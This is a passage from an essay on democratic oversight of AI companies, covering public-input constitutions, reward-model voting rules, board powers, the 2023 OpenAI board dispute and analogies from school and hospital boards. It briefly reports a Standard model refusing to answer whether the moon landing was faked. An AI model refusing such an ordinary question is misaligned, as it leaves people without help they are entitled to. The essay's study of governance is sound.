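$$\text{consensus} = p_A \times p_B$$

A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 50 percent in the other scores 0.45. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches with roughly 85 percent support in both groups.

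*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is too strong, since a bare majority could not get anything into the constitution. But the scoring protects a minority only if its votes put it in a separate opinion group. Suppose disabled people make up 10 percent of each of the two opinion groups, and all of them reject a statement that 95 percent of the other participants support. Support in each group is then 85.5 percent, the score is 0.731, and the statement goes into the constitution. Huang and colleagues could not have detected such a case because they did not break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy.

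To train a model on the result, staff rewrote each statement as an instruction for choosing between two responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. A grader model applied these instructions to pairs of responses, and its choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness in training. The researchers trained a Public model on the new constitution and a Standard model on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the human judgements of helpfulness, so that any difference between the models could only come from the constitutions.

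| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which the Standard model's 22-point lead means that raters prefer it in about 53 percent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call that difference only just statistically significant. The Public model's clearest gain was on a test of social bias, which asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and records whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The Public model did so less in all nine categories. The improvement was especially large for disability, perhaps because the public had asked for an AI that adapts to disabled people, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention.

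The two models also handled controversy differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. The public had asked for impartiality, and on political opinion questions the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every American political group, probably because it more often declined to take a side.

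Anthropic's staff made many decisions that the participants never saw. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes early versions of both models that answered "hey" by apologising for previous inappropriate and harmful responses. Staff had included too much harmlessness data, and they fixed the problem by giving it less weight, without changing either constitution. They also used the same training questions for both models, which they later thought was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those questions. They doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors. An elected board would depend on its engineers at least as heavily.

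The constitution also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. One public principle favours clear and concise answers, and another discourages information that the model isn't confident about. These conflict when a doctor asks about a poorly studied drug combination, and the participants never said which should take priority. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise the public constitution for leaving such conflicts unresolved and for its vague wording.

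Their alternative starts with specific questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviews people about what a good answer should pay attention to, and participants then judge which of two considerations is wiser in that situation. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 percent thought the result was fair, even if their own consideration was not judged the wisest. Considerations from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had named these women as experts. The method would suit an elected board, which could put the doctor's question to patients and record which concern takes priority. But Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on their results, so it is unclear how well engineers could use them.

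Anthropic never used the public's constitution for a product. It continued to use one that employees had put together for Claude, its commercial model, though in 2024 it added a principle on disability from the experiment. The participants had no say in which of their principles the company kept.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked for public input on an existing document, its Model Spec. In February 2025, it announced a revised version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* and said it was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. It published the results of a survey that August.

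For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Kenya. They had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'.

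The two agreed about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec, which makes the 80 percent figure weaker evidence for the Spec.

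Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns and tested whether new wording would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, a researcher could not read every response if a million people took part.

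OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, weighing the participants' preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey did not cover. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, OpenAI accepted a change on political content written for a broad audience, declined to allow political content tailored to particular people, and put off a decision on erotica.

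OpenAI had a good reason to be careful about tailored political content. A participant may find one personalised campaign message harmless, but the company has to consider the effect of someone ordering ten million. An elected board might well have made the same decision. But the reviewers answered to OpenAI's management, and the participants could not appeal. OpenAI also did not ask them whether its proposed changes matched what they had meant, which it lists as a limitation of the study. It said changes to the highest-ranking rules were less likely to be adopted, so public input had the least influence on the rules that override all the others.

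In a later statement, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public feedback. If it had an elected board, it could keep most of the method. The same survey could produce proposals for the directors, who would publish their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one and answer to voters at the next election.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

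Even if a board chose every rater and wrote every guideline, the training method would still determine how to combine the preferences of raters who disagree, which is a political decision. A reward model gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found that when raters differ in ways not recorded in the model's data, such as income, standard training ranks the answers by **Borda count**, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it, and the option with the most points wins.

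Suppose the screening company trains a model to write rejection letters. Letter X gives no reasons, Y gives one sentence of explanation, and Z gives a full assessment. Sixty percent of raters find reasons humiliating and rank the letters X, Y, Z. The other 40 percent want to know why they failed and rank them Y, Z, X.

| Letter | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
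| X, no reasons | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Y, one sentence | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Z, full assessment | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Y wins by 1.4 to 1.2, although 60 percent of raters prefer X to Y. X would also beat Z with 60 percent of the vote, so a series of two-way votes would choose X.

The reward model never adds up any points. It looks for the three scores that best fit all the comparisons together. If raters see each pair equally often, the best fit satisfies

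$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

for every letter $i$, where $r_i$ is its score and $p_{ij}$ is the share of raters who prefer it to letter $j$. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for the letter, and the right side is its actual number, which equals its average Borda points. The letter with the most points therefore gets the highest score. Here Y scores about 0.3 higher than X, because every rater prefers Y to Z and that pulls Y's score up. The model then predicts that only 42 percent of raters prefer X to Y, when 60 percent do.

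Y may well be the better letter, since nobody ranks it last and 40 percent of raters rank X last. But if staff had left out Z, which nobody ranks first, X would have won by 60 to 40. The engineer who decides which letters raters compare can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that designers end up with a voting rule of this kind even when they mean to stay neutral.

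Borda count also barely reflects how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a few low-income students badly need to hear about Pell Grants, which are federal grants for students like them. Preference learning gives their need too little weight, because a rater who finds an answer essential and a rater who finds it slightly better both record one preference. The disabled applicants at the screening company could lose out in the same way. Raters could instead score how much each answer matters to them, and a model trained on those scores would learn the average benefit, but raters would then have a reason to exaggerate.

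The board therefore has to choose the voting rule as well as the values. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system that would make this choice visible. It trains a small reward model for each rater, which takes few comparisons because the reward models share components. When someone asks a question, the main model drafts several answers, a jury of reward models ranks them, and a voting rule uses the rankings to select one. The board could name the jury's members and replace the rule without retraining the main model. After an election, it could also add new raters using only a few comparisons from each.

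Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, the method ICANN used for its directors. Language models often draft several nearly identical answers, and under this method the result doesn't change when duplicates split their supporters' votes. Instant-runoff voting would choose letter X, which has 60 percent of the first choices. Freedman has tried the system only with simulated raters, whose values she based on different centuries, and found that both the jury's membership and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. It is still uncertain whether a reward model votes on a new question as the person it represents would.

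### Choosing among finished constitutions

Members of the People's AI Constitution Council, which Frazier proposed in June 2026, would avoid most of this technical work. The council would consist of 100 Americans chosen by lot for two-year terms. After a three-month briefing on AI, they would select three constitutions from a pool rather than draft their own. AI companies, universities and nonprofit research organisations could submit constitutions, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures.

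The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check the submissions for gaps and serious risks, and would evaluate the models companies trained on them. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to use one of the three chosen constitutions. Frazier expects that few would refuse and give up the contracts, and that other large customers would start asking for the same standard.

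Choosing a constitution is much easier than drafting one, especially if members can see how models trained on each text behave. But the companies would probably write most of the submissions. If every submission put quick answers ahead of admitting uncertainty, the first council could not correct it. The ban on drafting would end with that council, since later ones could amend the constitutions. The signature route would also help. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* notes that OpenAI has placed its Spec in the public domain, so a patients' association could rewrite the passages on medical advice and submit its own version.

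The council would have no say over data, reward weights, raters or voting rules. Two companies could adopt the same constitution and still produce quite different models. Anthropic accidentally produced different models from one constitution when it got the reward weights wrong. With three constitutions to choose from, a company would also tend to pick the one that changed its product least. It could train one model for the government and sell another to hospitals, so a patient's doctor might never use a model the council had influenced.

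An elected board could borrow the idea of choosing from a pool of drafts and fix its main defect by sending drafts back. For example, it could ask three teams, at least one from outside the company, to write competing rules on medical advice. The directors would read the answers a model gave under each set of rules before reading the rules themselves.

### Setting, approving and vetoing

A board that sets objectives chooses the result that staff must train towards. If the board can only approve objectives, staff propose them, and the old objective stays in force until the board agrees. If it has a veto instead, staff go ahead with a proposal unless the board blocks it.

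Suppose the company now uses version 1 of the screening model, and most directors want version 3. The managers want to keep version 1, but they need the board's approval to launch a new product. A board with the power to set the objective gets version 3. If the board can only approve or veto, the managers can propose version 2 together with the new product, and the directors will probably accept because refusing would leave them with version 1. The side that makes the proposals therefore has most of the advantage. The board gets some of it back if the objective expires after a year, because a refusal would then leave the managers with nothing to sell.

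Approval and veto differ mainly in what happens when the board is slow. A company may adjust its training hundreds of times a year. If each adjustment needed the board's approval, the work would stop between meetings. Under a veto, adjustments would go ahead by default, and directors with other jobs would let most of them through unread.

Directors with the power to set objectives can ask for something impossible. None of the three versions keeps 80 percent of recruits for a year and also closes the gap in interview rates. If the board demands both, staff will say it can't be done, and the directors may have no way to check. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can easily use technical requirements as a reason to ignore the public altogether. For the most technical choices, such as a model's architecture (its basic design), they suggest letting people choose only among designs that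 can do the job, or using people's preferences to rule out unacceptable ones. A board would need only a veto to rule out designs.

The board's powers to set, approve and veto suit different decisions. The board should set the few requirements that affected people can judge by results, such as the largest acceptable gap between groups. It should approve the constitution, the selection of raters and the voting rule, which need expert drafting but involve political choices. For architecture and routine adjustments, a veto is enough, as long as staff must report any change that affects a result covered by the board's requirements.

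### Why a model may not follow its objective

A company can accept the board's objective, train on it in good faith and still produce a model that departs from it. One reason is that training may include too few examples of a principle applied to a particular subject. Suppose a constitution has 58 principles, as Anthropic's did in the 2023 experiment, and the grader applies one at random to each pair of responses. If one training question in 100 concerns medicines, the grader would apply the principle about admitting uncertainty to a medicines question about once in 5,800 comparisons, or around 17 times in 100,000. The model may learn the principle from other subjects and apply it to medicine, but nobody can be sure without testing it.

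The grader may also misread a principle, particularly a vague one, and the model learns the misreading. Other rewards can outweigh a principle, for example if the company also trains the model on ratings from users who prefer confident answers. Once the model is in use, people will ask it questions unlike any in its training.

There is little evidence on how closely models follow particular principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the Public model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated whether models trained in this way follow a specific principle. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models followed the Model Spec better than before but that there was "still significant room for growth". Frazier (2026) considers constitutions very effective and describes Anthropic's recent models as arguably its best aligned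 so far. He may be right about the models' overall behaviour, but a model that generally behaves well can still ignore a particular rule that patients asked for.

The board should have outside evaluators test each important principle separately, both in cases where it should apply and in cases where it shouldn't. For the principle about admitting uncertainty, they could collect 1,000 questions that doctors have asked about drug combinations, half with thin evidence and half with a settled answer. If the model warns the doctor in 480 of the 500 uncertain cases but also in 400 of the 500 settled ones, training has taught it to attach warnings to nearly every answer, and doctors will soon stop reading them.

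## Removing technical staff

Suppose the job-screening model keeps marking applicants down for gaps in their work history months after the board told staff to stop. The engineers may have tried in good faith and failed. But one of them may have given the difference between groups almost no weight because she cared more about accuracy, or because the head of research told her to. A board that can't remove anyone can do little more than repeat the instruction.

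Directors could also remove staff who did their jobs well. If a safety researcher finds that a medical chatbot misses dangerous drug interactions, directors who promised their voters an early release may want to replace the researcher. Elected directors may be more tempted to do this than appointed ones, because they need achievements to show voters at the next election.

### Three kinds of dismissal

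How much harm the power could do depends on whom the board can dismiss. The rules for each post might look like this:

| | Chief executive | Head of research or safety | Individual engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Loss of the board's confidence | Repeated failure to carry out an objective, or hiding results | Deliberately overriding an objective, or falsifying a test |
| Evidence | Directors' own dealings with her, backed by documents | An auditor's comparison of instructions, training records and results | Records of what the engineer knew and changed |
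| Hearing | A written case and time to reply | A hearing before a panel with technical members | The company's disciplinary hearing |
| Appeal | None against the decision; a court or arbitrator for money owed | An independent panel that can reverse the decision | An independent reviewer, then a court or tribunal |
| Main limit in employment law | Her contract, which may promise severance pay | Protection for whistleblowers | Bans on discrimination and retaliation; in Britain, also unfair dismissal |

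Loss of confidence is a good enough reason to dismiss a chief executive, because board members rely on what she tells them and can judge her honesty for themselves. Delaware boards can usually dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct, and patient-majority boards at American health centres have a similar power over the directors who run the centres. A hearing is still useful, since it may correct a mistake and helps convince everyone else that the decision was right.

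Directors know much less about a head of research than about the chief executive, to whom she normally reports. They need an auditor to establish whether she ignored an objective or found it impossible to meet. A head of safety needs more protection than a head of research, because her job includes giving the company unwelcome news.

Individual engineers are the hardest to judge. Suppose an auditor examines 100 cases in which a model missed the board's target, and in 10 of them an engineer deliberately ignored it. If the auditor catches 8 of those 10 but also wrongly blames an engineer in 9 of the other 90, more than half of the 17 engineers the auditor accuses are innocent. The board should therefore be able to order an investigation but should leave the decision on removal to the company's ordinary disciplinary process.

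In nearly every American state, including California, an employer can normally dismiss an engineer without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. British employees who have worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal are entitled to a fair reason and a fair procedure. An American company's board would have to provide for a hearing in its own rules.

### Disobedience and dissent

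California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has also protected safety staff at developers of the most capable models when they report a catastrophic danger. The researcher who found the missed drug interactions might have neither protection. Perhaps no law requires the chatbot to catch such interactions, and the harm could fail to meet the act's definition of a catastrophe.

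The founding documents should distinguish dissent from disobedience. Staff should be free to argue against an objective, record their objections, and take safety findings to a regulator, but not to train the model on a different objective and tell the board that they followed its instructions. An engineer who openly refuses to work on something she thinks is dangerous is a harder case. Moving her to other work would usually be enough, since the board can find out what she objects to and someone else can do the training.

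A board that wants to punish someone for a safety finding will seldom admit it. One safeguard is to have the independent panel automatically review any removal within a year of an unwelcome finding, and to make the board prove that it would have removed the person anyway. The company should also give the panel the finding before the person leaves, so that the removal doesn't keep the finding from the panel.

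Anonymous reporting helps too. OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors in 2024, after an outside review of Sam Altman's dismissal. But if only three people ran a test, managers can probably guess who reported the result.

### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders made the decision. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, the bylaws let a majority add or remove directors, and investors had no seat on the board. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news a few minutes before Altman did.

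In its announcement, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed in 2026 that the directors had more evidence than they published. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering it, RTÉ reported. He confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Toner testified that the decision had no single cause. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Altman testified that the board had offered him little justification,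 Quartz (2026) reported.

The board made Murati interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as its chairman but wanted him to stay as president. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, reconstruct what happened next. By 18 November, investors and employees were pressing the board to bring Altman and Brockman back, and sources said the board wanted to. The next day it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories said Microsoft had promised jobs for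 all of them. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that Microsoft finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours and thought that hiring Altman's team could cost nearly $25 billion. That is almost twice the $13 billion Microsoft invested in OpenAI, so it had good reason to prefer a settlement.

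The directors agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. Three of the four who had dismissed him resigned, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

By then the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal for a committee of the new board, examining more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It found that a loss of trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The old directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. The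 new directors owed their seats to the settlement and so had an interest in the review's conclusions, but the old board's failure to hold a hearing is hard to dispute.

Musk later asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case without deciding whether his accusations were true (Michigan Public, 2026). This was two and a half years after the board fired Altman, so a court is a poor substitute for a board that can act.

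### Legitimacy or leverage

In *We need to democratize AI*, written within days of the dismissal, Landemore and the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas blamed the reversal partly on the board's lack of legitimacy. They define legitimacy as "the authority to issue binding orders". They objected that four people had made such an important decision without answering to anyone and had explained it only vaguely, but they took no position on whether the directors were right about Altman. They would make AI companies answer to citizens' assemblies, which they believe have a better claim to speak for humanity.

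A simpler explanation is that the board couldn't run OpenAI without people and equipment that others controlled. The staff knew how to build the models. Microsoft helped supply the computing power that ran them (O'Brien, 2023), and it could also offer the staff jobs.

The testimony mostly supports the simpler explanation. Toner said Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" and made the threat to leave much more credible, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Sutskever said he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. In these accounts, neither of them changed course because they doubted the board's right to decide. Murati had her own complaints about Altman's honesty but still campaigned for his return.

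Microsoft also influenced who joined the new board, though it had no formal right to choose anyone. GeekWire reported that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that a person he suggested later became a director. He testified, correctly, that the board could have ignored him, but doing so that week would have been risky.

Legitimacy helps explain why so few employees took the directors' side. Shear, whom the board had chosen, threatened to resign unless it gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Nadella said he couldn't get clear answers either. The employees' letter attacked the directors' competence and their handling of the dismissal. If the directors had published the main points of Sutskever's memo with Altman's reply, a few hundred employees might have stayed, perhaps enough to keep the company going.

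That is a reason for any board to explain itself, whether appointed or elected. The employees wanted the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, and named Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd. They didn't ask for a public vote. Elected directors might have had more support from politicians and the public, but they would still have needed engineers and computers by Monday morning.

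### Teachers in Ocean Hill-Brownsville

A conflict in New York's schools is a useful test because the board there had much closer ties to the people it served. In 1967 the city created three experimental districts, one of them in Ocean Hill-Brownsville, a mostly Black and Puerto Rican part of Brooklyn. The local governing board included parents elected by other parents. The Zinn Education Project describes the districts as having power over hiring, policy and budgets, but the city, the teachers' union and the local board disagreed about how far that power went.

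The board first used its power to appoint principals. The historian Wendell Pritchett, quoted in *1968 New York City teachers' strike*, says it named five over the union's objections, including the city's first Puerto Rican principal, who greatly increased parents' participation at his school. Reviewers for the Ford Foundation thought the 1967–68 school year had brought positive change.

On 9 May 1968, the board ordered 19 teachers and other staff out of the district's schools. Sources disagree on whether they were fired or transferred. The Zinn Education Project says that the board fired them for poor performance. Tempest calls them transfers, which it says were common in other districts, and puts the number at about fifty, far above the usual figure. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2016) calls them firings that broke the union's contract. A transferred teacher kept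 her salary but lost her school without a hearing. A retired judge, Francis Rivers, later heard charges against ten of the teachers and found the charges unproven, but the local board still wouldn't take the teachers back.

Some teachers walked out locally in May, and the union called three citywide strikes that autumn. According to Black America Web's *Little Known Black History Fact* (2014), a majority of New York's 58,000 teachers stopped work, and schools closed for 36 days, affecting more than a million pupils. On 17 November, the state's education commissioner took over the district, moved three of its principals and reinstated the teachers.

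Ocean Hill-Brownsville's schools stayed open, and their test scores improved, according to Black America Web. A few months of scores from such a disrupted year are weak evidence about the effect of the removals. The strikes show more clearly that the local board needed the cooperation of teachers across the city as well as the support of local parents. Like OpenAI's directors, the board removed people without a hearing that others accepted, then faced opposition from a workforce it couldn't replace.

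The comparison is limited because race shaped the whole dispute, and because the teachers had a strong union and a contract, which most AI engineers lack. But engineers may not need a union to act together if a rival company offers to hire all of them.

### Principals in Chicago

Chicago gave elected parents power over school principals but not over individual teachers. Under a 1988 state law, each school elected a council, usually with six parents, two other local residents, two teachers and the principal. The law stripped every principal of tenure (Karp, *Parent Power in Chicago*) and put principals on four-year contracts. The council evaluated its principal every year and decided at the end of the contract whether to offer another. When the first decisions came in 1990, a district spokesman told Education Week that the process was mostly going "according to procedure and without incident."

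For *Charting Reform* (1997), Ryan, Bryk and colleagues surveyed 1,943 council members. Just over 80 percent of the teachers, parents and residents said that their council had interviewed several candidates for principal and checked the finalists' references. Of newly hired principals, 85 percent called the process fair, but candidates who were not hired might have judged it less favorably.

The councils were less careful about evaluating the principals they already had. More than half of the members described a formal evaluation with explicit criteria, but 32 percent described a minimal one, and 12 percent said there had been none. Under half of the principals said they were told the criteria at the start of the year, while two-thirds of the other members thought they had been. A council that never evaluates its principal has no fair basis for ending her contract. Ryan and colleagues judged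 that 50 to 60 percent of councils worked well and 10 to 15 percent had serious problems. Newspapers had reported councils firing good principals, but few cases of abuse were documented.

Laing, Rivkin and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Governance and the Quality of School Leadership*, followed almost 1,500 principals between 1993 and 2014. Of the principals' contracts, 48.8 percent ended in renewal and 3 percent in removal by the district. In the other 48.2 percent, the principal left during or at the end of the contract. The records don't show whether the council refused a new contract or the principal didn't want one, so the 48.2 percent is not a dismissal rate.

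The study measured principals' effectiveness by their pupils' progress on tests. A principal one standard deviation better than average raised scores by roughly 0.04 to 0.065 standard deviations a year, a modest effect that adds up over years of schooling. Less effective principals were more likely to leave. This pattern was stronger where parents had more education and more of them worked in management, but weaker where more parents voted in council elections.

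After a principal's contract ended, whether or not the principal stayed, effectiveness improved more in schools with better-off parents and higher turnout, though these results were only marginally significant. They suggest that elected boards may be worst at using the power to keep or replace a principal where it is most needed, since poor schools tended to have fewer voters and fewer parents with management experience. For an AI board, this is a reason to pay for independent advice for directors elected by disabled applicants or patients.

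Nobody can tell from these data whether the councils made Chicago's schools better overall, because the records begin after the reform. A 1993 study found progress, but also found that more than 83,000 children were in elementary schools "left behind by reform" (Education Week, 1993). In 2013, Chicago's fourth graders scored 206 in reading on a national test, above the city's 2002 score but below the 212 average for big-city districts (Education Week, 2014). By then the city had been through two further rounds of reform, so the scores are weak evidence of the councils' effect.

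The Chicago case is better evidence for an elected board's power over a chief executive than over engineers, because a principal runs a whole school. Chicago also avoided a dispute like New York's, probably because the law had changed principals' terms of employment in advance, and each decision concerned only one person and came on a known date.

### Weaker powers

In a **vote of no confidence**, directors declare publicly that they no longer trust someone but leave her in her post. At OpenAI, this would have forced the directors to explain themselves before acting and let employees hear both sides. It would also have warned Altman, who might have used the time to organise the staff against the board. A board could limit that risk by holding a binding vote about two weeks later and requiring board approval for releases and senior dismissals until then.

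A right of **consent to senior appointments** would let the board refuse a head of research who didn't intend to follow its objectives. It would avoid many later dismissals, and choosing people seems to be what Chicago's councils did best. In Ocean Hill-Brownsville, the union objected to the new principals but went on strike over the removals. Managers could evade the rule by leaving an acting head in place, so an acting appointment should lapse after about 90 days. Consent also wouldn't help if an appointee later changed her mind, unless she had a fixed term that the board must agree to renew.

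A board could also be allowed to remove staff **only after an independent finding**. Chicago moved partway towards this in 1995, when the state let the district put a failing school on probation. The principal then had a year to improve before the district could replace her. In a model by Laing and colleagues, the threat of intervention improves even schools that the district never takes over. By the same reasoning, safety researchers may soften their reports if they think the board could remove them, even if it never does.

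The protection depends on who makes the finding. In the late 1990s, Chicago's schools chief, Paul Vallas, backed a bill under which a council could be overruled if it wanted to keep a principal rated unsatisfactory. Lutton thought this would erode the central power of the 1988 law. If an AI company's managers chose the panel, they could protect a head of research who ignored the board, or help the board remove a troublesome head of safety. The tribunal that hears election disputes could instead choose the panel's members from a list of people who have never worked for the company.

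Fixed terms and board consent suit a head of research, who should be removed during a term only after a finding. The same rules should apply to a head of safety, and the chief executive should also be unable to dismiss her without the panel. Otherwise managers could dismiss her when the rules forbid the board to do so.

The board should keep the power to dismiss the chief executive directly, because it can't supervise someone who misleads it if it needs permission to remove them. Before using this power, it should have a written case ready to publish and a successor who has seen the evidence and agreed to serve. The company's contract for computing power should stay in force whoever is in charge. As far as the law allows, the contract should also bar the supplier from recruiting the company's staff as a group for several months after a change of chief executive. The board can't stop individual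 engineers from leaving, since California doesn't enforce agreements that keep employees from joining a competitor, but it could offer them bonuses for staying through the following year, which would cost far less than $25 billion.

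## How lay boards cope with expertise, secrecy and speed

An elected board can replace a head of research who misleads it, but only if it notices. A director elected by patients might have to judge a chatbot within a few days, from tests she can't run herself, and without telling the patients what she has read. Patients on the boards of American health centres, elected governors of English hospitals and worker directors in German companies have all faced milder versions of this problem for at least two decades, though none of them oversees a technology that changes as fast as AI.

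### Patients on health centre boards

The US government funds about 1,400 community health centres, which provide primary care mainly to people on low incomes. According to the centres' national association (NACHC 2023), each board must have 9 to 25 members, and at least 51 percent must be patients of the centre.

The board meets every month. It approves the centre's sites, opening hours and services, sets its policies, evaluates its performance and chooses its director. HRSA's *Board Authority*, guidance from the federal agency that funds the centres, leaves staff to carry out the policies. For example, a board can decide that the clinic will open in the evenings, but it doesn't tell a doctor how to treat an infection.

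These boards are not usually elected. Each centre's bylaws set out how it chooses board members. HRSA must approve the process, which has to produce a board representative of the patients. No outside organisation may choose the chair or most of the members, according to HRSA's instructions for inspectors. That stops a local hospital from taking over the board, but it tends to leave sitting members to pick their successors, as at OpenAI's Foundation.

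HRSA can waive the patient-majority requirement at centres funded only to serve farmworkers, homeless people or residents of public housing. The exception is understandable because these patients may find it hardest to attend a monthly meeting. But it also means some of the people with the least influence elsewhere can lose their majority on the board.

A board with a patient majority may still not resemble the clinic's patients, since a lawyer who gets her flu vaccination there counts as a patient. Brad Wright's *Who Governs Federally Qualified Health Centers?* (2013) found that patient members who resembled the typical patient made up only a minority of all board members. His interviews with 30 members confirmed a wide social and economic gap.

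The centres nevertheless provide good care. Goldman, Chu and colleagues (2012) compared them with private practices on 18 measures of quality. The centres did better on six, worse on one and about the same on the rest, although their patients were poorer and sicker. This comparison can't show that patient majorities improve care, because the centres also differ from private practices in funding and staffing. In another 2013 study, Wright found that centres with more patients on the board tended to have weaker finances, though poverty in the area could explain part of that. Together the studies suggest that a lay majority is compatible with competent professional work, contrary to the claim that lay control must end in disaster.

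### Elected governors in English hospitals

An NHS foundation trust is a public hospital organisation with more independence from ministers than an ordinary NHS trust. Local people, patients and staff can join as members and elect most of its council of governors, and local organisations appoint the rest. The governors sit above the board of directors but don't run the hospital.

The governors' formal powers look strong. They appoint the chair and the other non-executive directors, and approve the choice of chief executive. In the parliamentary debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2026), the Conservative MP Caroline Johnson listed other decisions that need the consent of more than half the governors, including mergers, major transactions and changes to the trust's constitution. Governors must also approve any increase of 5 percent or more in the trust's income from outside the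 NHS.

Few patients help choose hospital governors. King's College Hospital in London has more than 20,000 voting members and treats a million patients a year, a serving governor wrote in LabourList's *Labour must not weaken democratic accountability in the NHS* (2026). Even if all the members were patients, they would be only about 2 percent of the people treated. The governor argues that the council represents everyone who uses the hospital, but most of those people haven't joined as members, so they can't vote.

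Governors may also have less influence than their powers suggest. Peter Prinsley, a Labour MP, told the same parliamentary committee that some governors had complained to him about this, and that he knew of no case where governors had particularly influenced a trust. In a modest counterexample from the LabourList article, a governor spent nine months photographing parking problems until the hospital solved them. He could collect that evidence with a camera, but he would need figures from the managers, and someone to interpret them, to find out whether too many patients die after surgery.

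Researchers have not isolated the governors' effect on care. *Autonomy and Performance in the Public Sector* (Verzulli, Jacobs and Goddard, 2018) compared hospitals before and after they became foundation trusts with hospitals that did not convert, and found little effect on finances, quality or staff satisfaction in most areas. Conversion introduced governors and greater independence at the same time, so the benefits of one could have offset the harm of the other.

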